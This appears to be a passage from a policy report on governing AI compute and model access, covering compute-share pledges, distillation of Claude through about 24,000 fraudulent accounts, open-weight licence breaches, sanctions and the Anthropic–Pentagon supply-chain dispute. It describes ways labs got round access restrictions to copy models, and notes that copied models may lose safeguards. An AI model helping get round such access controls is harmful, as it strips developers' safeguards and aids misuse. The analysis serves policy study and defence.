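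*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out the accounting that a share rule would need. A company would log every job with its user, chips and chip-hours, classify each job as capability work or not, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe a random sample of the projects it had classified as non-capability work, and an outside auditor would check the whole disclosure. Dean and Larsen accept that a company determined to cheat could defeat this basic version by mislabeling capability work or doing it on someone else's machines. They think further measures could limit the error to about 6%.

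### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In the best-known promise of compute for safety research, a laboratory pledged its own chips. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and said the company was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years.

As worded, OpenAI's promise covered a fixed quantity of compute, not a continuing share. If OpenAI's compute later grew tenfold, the promised chips would be 2% of the total. The announcement set no yearly schedule or counting method and named no auditor. One source in Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

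About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. Five of them said the problem worsened after the failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, while another said it had existed from the start. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2%.

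Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to him, but Leike's public statement supports their account. It's harder to prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The company had promised the compute for a research problem and said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could count alignment work done by other teams. The four-year period also runs until July 2027. The promise was so loosely worded that the company could fail to give the team the chips it expected without clearly breaching any term.

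No laboratory appears to have made an audited pledge of this kind since, and the nearest thing is a measurement. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures on how the company divides its compute and said that outside evaluators embedded in the company would monitor such figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that the 6% figure covers 13 to 20 July and is the company's own estimate. Anthropic did not promise to keep the share at or above 6%. If Dean and Larsen's 6% error is a share of all of a company's compute, it would be at least as large as Anthropic's entire safety share, which is 6% of research compute alone.

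Other recent commitments concern different things:

- The White House accord that six companies signed in September covers internal controls, outside assessment and reporting to the board, according to Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. It does not mention shares of compute.
- In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, who will start with alignment and safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their access falls short of what Altman had promised.
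- Anthropic said on 30 November that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and delaying its next large training run by at least six weeks, as reported by Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

In August 2026, OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring added about 20% to compute costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The 2023 pledge was also for 20%, but that compute was for research, while the monitoring checks what the company's own systems are doing. A new pledge that didn't separate the two could be met largely by monitoring that the company already needed.

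### What remains after a grant ends

When the protein group's year on the supercomputer is over, the operator closes its accounts, but the group keeps the trained heart-disease model. If adapting the model to toxins took 1% of the 420,000 chip-hours used to train it, the group would need 4,200 chip-hours, or about three days on 57 rented chips. The cap on the first grant would not limit this work.

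Laws that regulate AI models above a training-compute threshold have a similar weakness. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines several ways around these thresholds, including fine-tuning, reusing a trained model to train another, and expanding an existing model. In each case the developer builds on a model that has already been trained, so counting only the new compute leaves out the compute used to train the earlier model.

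The group also keeps the data it cleaned and its record of which experiments failed, which could save a later project many chip-hours. Its members can take what they learned about running a training job across dozens of chips to any employer. Public computing programmes usually want this, since training researchers is one reason they are funded. A grantor worried about misuse may see the same skills as a risk, but it could hardly forbid people to use what they have learned.

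Some grantors set terms for the results and weights that remain after the computing ends, such as the 2024 EuroHPC scheme's ban on military use of results and the January 2026 chip rule's limits on transferring weights. Compliance is hard to check because monitoring usually stops when the computing does, and a military laboratory could take an interest in the results years later. A grantor could require the recipient to delete the weights, but it couldn't confirm that no copy remained.

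The grantor has more control if it keeps the weights from the start and gives the group only API access. Science would lose considerably, because other researchers could not inspect or adapt the model. Isambard-AI takes the opposite approach and requires users to make their results freely available.

### Copying a model through its answers

Withholding the weights doesn't fully protect a model either, because a customer can distil it by training another model on its answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but a customer who does this may breach the terms of access.

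In February 2026 three leading US developers disclosed large-scale copying of this kind, according to Just Security. OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had found ways round its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. The most detailed figures are in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

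| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |

This averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a month. Anthropic says the copying showed up in the pattern across many accounts.

Anthropic identified the laboratories from its own records, with some corroboration from other companies, and says it has high confidence in the result. The figures measure how much text the laboratories collected, not how much their models improved. Anthropic claims that the laboratories' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models. It has an interest in this claim because it supports export controls and argues that the copying strengthens the case for them. DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges, so the numbers alone are weak evidence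 for the claim about that laboratory. Fortune (2026) questioned where illicit copying ends and standard industry practice begins.

Better identity checks might have stopped some of these fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has since tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says are the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

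Monitoring requests also doesn't show what an honest customer later does with the answers. Suppose a software firm uses a model for a year to review its own code, as its application said, and stores 50,000 of the answers. It then trains a small model on them. Every request served the stated purpose, so monitoring would have found nothing wrong. If the terms forbid this training, the breach happens on the firm's own machines.

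Detection also doesn't recover what a customer has already collected. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Closing the accounts could stop further copying, but MiniMax would still have the answers it had collected. Anthropic warns that a model trained this way is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so it may answer requests that Claude would refuse.

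A laboratory that distills a model still has to pay for the model's answers and have enough chips to train on them, and Anthropic argues that chip restrictions therefore limit distillation too. A grantor can also reduce the risk by giving customers finished results instead of direct access to the model, as Anthropic does with its code-scanning product, because a list of software flaws is much less useful for training a general model than millions of worked answers.

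### Purpose clauses in open-weight licences

A developer that publishes a model's weights can state a purpose limit only in the licence. Meta's terms for its Llama models forbid military use, but Reuters reported, in an article carried by the Taipei Times (2024), that Chinese researchers had used Llama to build ChatBIT, a military chatbot. Six researchers from three institutions described it in a June 2024 paper. Two of the institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army.

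The researchers further trained an early Llama model with 13 billion weights on military data, aiming to build a tool that could gather and process intelligence and help with operational decisions. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* treats this as a plain breach of the licence. Meta rejected the allegation that chatbots built on its model had military applications, according to Mobile World Live.

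The paper is good evidence that military-linked researchers could obtain and adapt Llama despite its licence. It is weaker evidence of any military advantage, since a prototype in a research paper may never be put into military use. Reuters could report the work because the researchers had published it. If a team had adapted Llama in secret, Meta would have had no record of it, since the model runs without contacting the company.

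RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that the terms for the later Llama 3 also prohibit military applications but are hard to enforce because anyone can modify a released model. The clause may still influence a commercial firm, whose lawyers will read the licence and whose customers may ask about it. It has much less influence over a foreign army's research institute, which has little to fear from an American company's lawsuit.

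William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Reuters in remarks carried by Pakistan Today that he didn't see how China could be kept out, because leading AI scientists in the United States and China work together too much. If he is right, keeping the weights of the strongest models private would stop people from downloading them, but much of the knowledge needed to build similar models would still spread through joint research.

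## Withdrawal, penalties and disputes over the terms

A grantor's mildest response to a breach is to narrow the grant, for example by moving a security firm from Red Team Access to Defense Access. The grantor can also suspend the grant while someone investigates, or end it. It may then try to recover the value of what the recipient used. Fines, blacklisting and prosecution affect the recipient beyond the grant, and mostly require a government.

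### Which sanctions fit which grant

| Sanction | API access | Computing time | Exported chips | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | A lower tier | Fewer hours or users | Smaller future shipments | Not possible |
| Suspension | Immediate | Immediate, including running jobs | Future deliveries only | Not possible |
| Removal | Account closed | Account closed, but the recipient keeps its results | Licence revoked, but the buyer keeps its chips | Permission ends, but the recipient keeps the file |
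| Repayment | Unused credits cancelled | Value of subsidised hours, in some countries | Rarely relevant, since the buyer paid | Damages, if the developer sues |
| Fines | Only if the user broke a law | Only if the user broke a law | Up to twice the value of the sale | Only if the user broke a law |
| Blacklisting | Later applications refused | Later proposals refused | Entity List | Little effect |
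| Prosecution | For crimes such as hacking | For crimes such as fraud | For wilful violations | For crimes committed with the model |

Under the UK's Subsidy Control Act 2022, a public authority can recover a subsidy that a firm used for something other than its intended purpose. If a small firm received £450,000 of free computing time and used half of it on an unrelated trading model, the authority could claim back about £225,000. It would first have to show how the firm used the computing time, and the firm might have no money left to return.

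Breaking a purpose limit is often not a crime. In 2021 the US Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money had not broken the federal anti-hacking law, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his department forbade using it for this purpose. By the same reasoning, a vetted tester who uses an AI model for private purposes probably doesn't commit a computer crime against the model's developer. Breaking into a server without its owner's permission is still a crime, and lying on the application may be fraud.

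Export law punishes the breach itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security can fine an exporter that didn't know it was breaking the rules, but a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation. If manufacturers ever build offline licences into chips, refusing to renew a licence would be a further sanction.

### When a breach pays

A recipient who cares only about money gains from a breach when:

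gain > chance of detection × penalty

The chance of detection has to include the chance of proving the case, because a suspicion that leads nowhere costs the recipient little.

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the maximum civil penalty for each violation is $300,000, adjusted for inflation (about $374,000 by 2025), or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. A wilful violation can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

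Suppose a distributor buys 333 H100s for $10 million and sells them to a forbidden buyer for $15 million, gaining $5 million. If the distributor faces the maximum civil penalty of $30 million, the sale is profitable on average when the chance of detection is below 5 ÷ 30, or about 17%. If prosecutors also won the maximum criminal fine and forfeiture of the $15 million, the total penalty would be $46 million and the threshold would fall to about 11%.

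The threshold doesn't depend on the size of the sale, because the penalty grows with it. This is a good feature of the law, since a fixed fine of $374,000 would be minor in a deal this large. But the Bureau often settles for less than the maximum. If the distributor expected to pay a quarter of the maximum, or $7.5 million, smuggling would be profitable on average unless the chance of detection was above two-thirds.

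The penalty also has to be collectable. A shell company with $500,000 in the bank can lose only $500,000, however large the fine, so owners who have already moved the profit elsewhere still make money overall, even if detection is certain. Prison is a stronger threat to owners within reach of an American court. A buyer in China usually isn't, and mainly risks losing future supplies.

The main penalty for breaking the terms of model access is losing future access. A testing firm with $2 million a year of work that depends on Red Team Access would be foolish to risk it by selling information about one client's flaws for $50,000. A fake company created for a single attack would lose only what it spent on paperwork. The threat of removal therefore deters only recipients who want to stay in the programme, so vetting has to keep out the rest.

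### Paying people to report smuggling

A grantor can also deter breaches by raising the chance of detection. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed in May 2026, would pay people who report illegal chip exports. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, an informant whose original information led to successful enforcement could receive between 10% and 30% of the fines collected. In the example above, an employee of the distributor who reported the breach could receive $3 million to $9 million from a maximum civil penalty.

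The bill would give the Bureau 120 days after enactment to open a secure platform for reports. A credible report would have to lead to a formal investigation within 60 days, with updates to the informant every 30 days. Employers could not dismiss or harass staff for lawfully reporting a violation. Federal employees acting within their duties and people linked to terrorism or sanctions lists could not claim an award.

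The approach suits smuggling because several people usually know about it, including whoever changes the labels in the warehouse. If rewards raised the chance of detection from 5% to 20%, the expected penalty in the example would rise from $1.5 million to $6 million, and the sale would no longer be profitable. Nobody knows how much rewards would actually raise the chance of detection.

Because awards come from fines the government collects, the incentive to report is weakest where smugglers use shell companies. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who introduced the bill, said reports had identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. An employee who exposed one of these networks might get nothing if the network's money was already abroad. The 60-day deadline would also add work for a thinly staffed agency.

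The Senate has passed the bill, but the House of Representatives must also pass it before the president can sign it. The bill covers only export violations, so a student who noticed the protein group training a language model on a public supercomputer would receive no reward for reporting it.

### Losing access without a breach

Severe sanctions deter more, but they also do more harm when the grantor is wrong. In the earlier example of 10,000 approved users, suspending everyone the filter flagged would cut off about 11 honest users for every misuser.

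Anthropic reserves the right to "review, narrow, or withdraw" access to its cyber programme at any time, "in our sole discretion if we see activity that violates our policies". The condition is a weak limit because Anthropic decides whether a violation has occurred. Its guidance does not commit it to giving notice or reasons, and describes no appeal against withdrawal. Rejected applicants can reapply, but the guidance doesn't cover anyone whose access Anthropic has withdrawn.

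There are good reasons to suspend access immediately and explain little at the time. If a thief is using an approved tester's login, a week's notice would give the thief another week of access, and a detailed explanation would help an attacker work out what the filters detect. But these reasons don't explain the lack of a review afterwards. Anthropic could name the rule it thinks a firm broke and let the firm reply before making the removal permanent. The University of Bristol comes closer to this with Isambard-AI, where it may suspend a user and then discuss the matter with the project leader.

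Recipients can also lose access through a technical error. In August 2026 a fault removed some researchers from OpenAI's programme for vetted security users. A fault can interrupt an investigation as much as a sanction does, and the researcher may waste time contesting a breach that nobody alleged. An automatic message that distinguished errors from enforcement would prevent some of that wasted time.

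Recipients of government decisions have more formal rights, but may be able to use them only after the decision. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic had 90 minutes to act, according to the company's account in TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours*. Its customers lost the service without warning and had no part in the proceedings.

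### Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon

Most grantors can refuse to supply a recipient that rejects their terms, but Anthropic found in 2026 that refusing a government can be expensive. The facts in dispute are unusually well documented because a federal judge set them out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a set of versions for national security work. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

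The court found that these two bans were "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. In practice, Anthropic had about as much control as a developer that hands over a copy of its weights. If the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak or a news report.

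In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of sensitive government systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

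Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The government later acknowledged that this went well beyond the law. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* lists the Justice Department's concessions in court, including that military contractors could still use Claude for other work.

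The formal notice reached Anthropic on 4 March and took effect at once. The company had 30 days to appeal, but it did not see the Pentagon's written reasons until after it sued. Under Secretary Emil Michael had written the memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat. On the day of the notice, he emailed the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

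### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It won one case and lost the other.

| | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | A person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
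| Court and date | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Could Anthropic interfere? | No, it had no access to delivered models | Yes, because it trains the model and could supply updates |
| Was it punishment for speech? | Yes | No, it followed failed contract talks |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The law allows a designation only if no less intrusive measures are reasonably available, and she found that the record did not show which ones the Pentagon had considered. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

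The Washington court ruled the other way partly because the second law is worded differently. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must involve malice because the words before it describe sabotage. The majority disagreed and also pointed to cases in which Claude had refused government tasks. In one such dispute, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial model until Anthropic helped arrange a suitable version.

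The majority had a point about training, since a developer can teach a model to refuse a kind of work before delivering it and so enforce a purpose limit without later access. But every supplier of a closed model can do the same. Judge Lin noted in the order that the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it, and that its record didn't explain why such tests would miss hidden behaviour.

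The courts also differed on urgency. The Washington court refused in April to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case*. War with Iran had begun within days of the dispute. Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the September ruling. Whitford (2026) reported that at the May hearing she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach".

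The September ruling affects companies that never dealt with Anthropic's terms. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that contractors may have to find out where they use Claude in government work, report it, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. It also asks whether a cloud company could now count as a supply chain risk for threatening to cut off a government customer that hadn't paid its bills. The answer is unclear under the majority's broad reading of "manipulate".

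On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, it argued that the majority had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor. The company also claims that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, a figure that no court has assessed. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions.

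### Mythos inside the government

Other parts of the government kept using Anthropic's models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos Preview despite the blacklisting, although how it was using the model was unclear.

In April the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Officials were worried about security, and also that Anthropic had too little computing power to add users without crowding out the government, which was itself a recipient. By June, Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations anyway.

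In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 because a government order on foreign nationals had led Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports, citing two unnamed people, that some analysts were told they would lose access, although the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements.

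A journalist at The Economist reported a separate account from a US official, who said the NSA's red teams had lost access to Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. If so, a public agency testing its own classified networks depended on a private company's list of approved users.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, had the opposite problem. It received full access to Mythos Preview that month, before the White House had set clear parameters for using the model, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). There was therefore no settled purpose against which anyone could check the agency's use.

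### Who may set the purposes of a state's use

The first argument for the government is that its officials are accountable. Voters can remove a president and Congress can investigate a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that officials answerable to the president and the public must make decisions about war, and that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

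Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a ban. The worry is that a commander under attack could not wait for that call. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a blog post about a CNBC interview, Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic's terms also ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. Those restrictions would be much broader than the two bans described in the court's order.

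Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because of reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits were based on knowledge of how Anthropic's models fail, and the company believed Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, so a clause allowing all lawful uses would permit the uses it was worried about. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

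The two bans deserve different treatment. Tests can help show whether a model picks targets reliably, and the developer has relevant evidence, so that limit could end once the model passed agreed tests. How far a state may watch its own citizens is a political question that a legislature has a much better claim to settle than a company does. Until a legislature does so, a company may still refuse to help, but its refusal protects people only if other suppliers refuse too. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns.

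The government's arguments are good reasons not to rely on a supplier whose conditions it rejects, but weaker reasons to blacklist that supplier, since cancelling the contract would also have ended the dependence. Early in the dispute, Lawfare similarly found that Claude raised some concerns about vendor reliability but that the designation exceeded what the law authorised. A supplier that expects to be punished for proposing limits may stop proposing them, and the government would then learn less about a model's weaknesses.

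Even if the Pentagon had accepted both bans, Anthropic could not have checked whether it complied. Judges, congressional committees and the Pentagon's inspector general have at least some power to demand classified records, so they might be able to check compliance if the limits were written into law.
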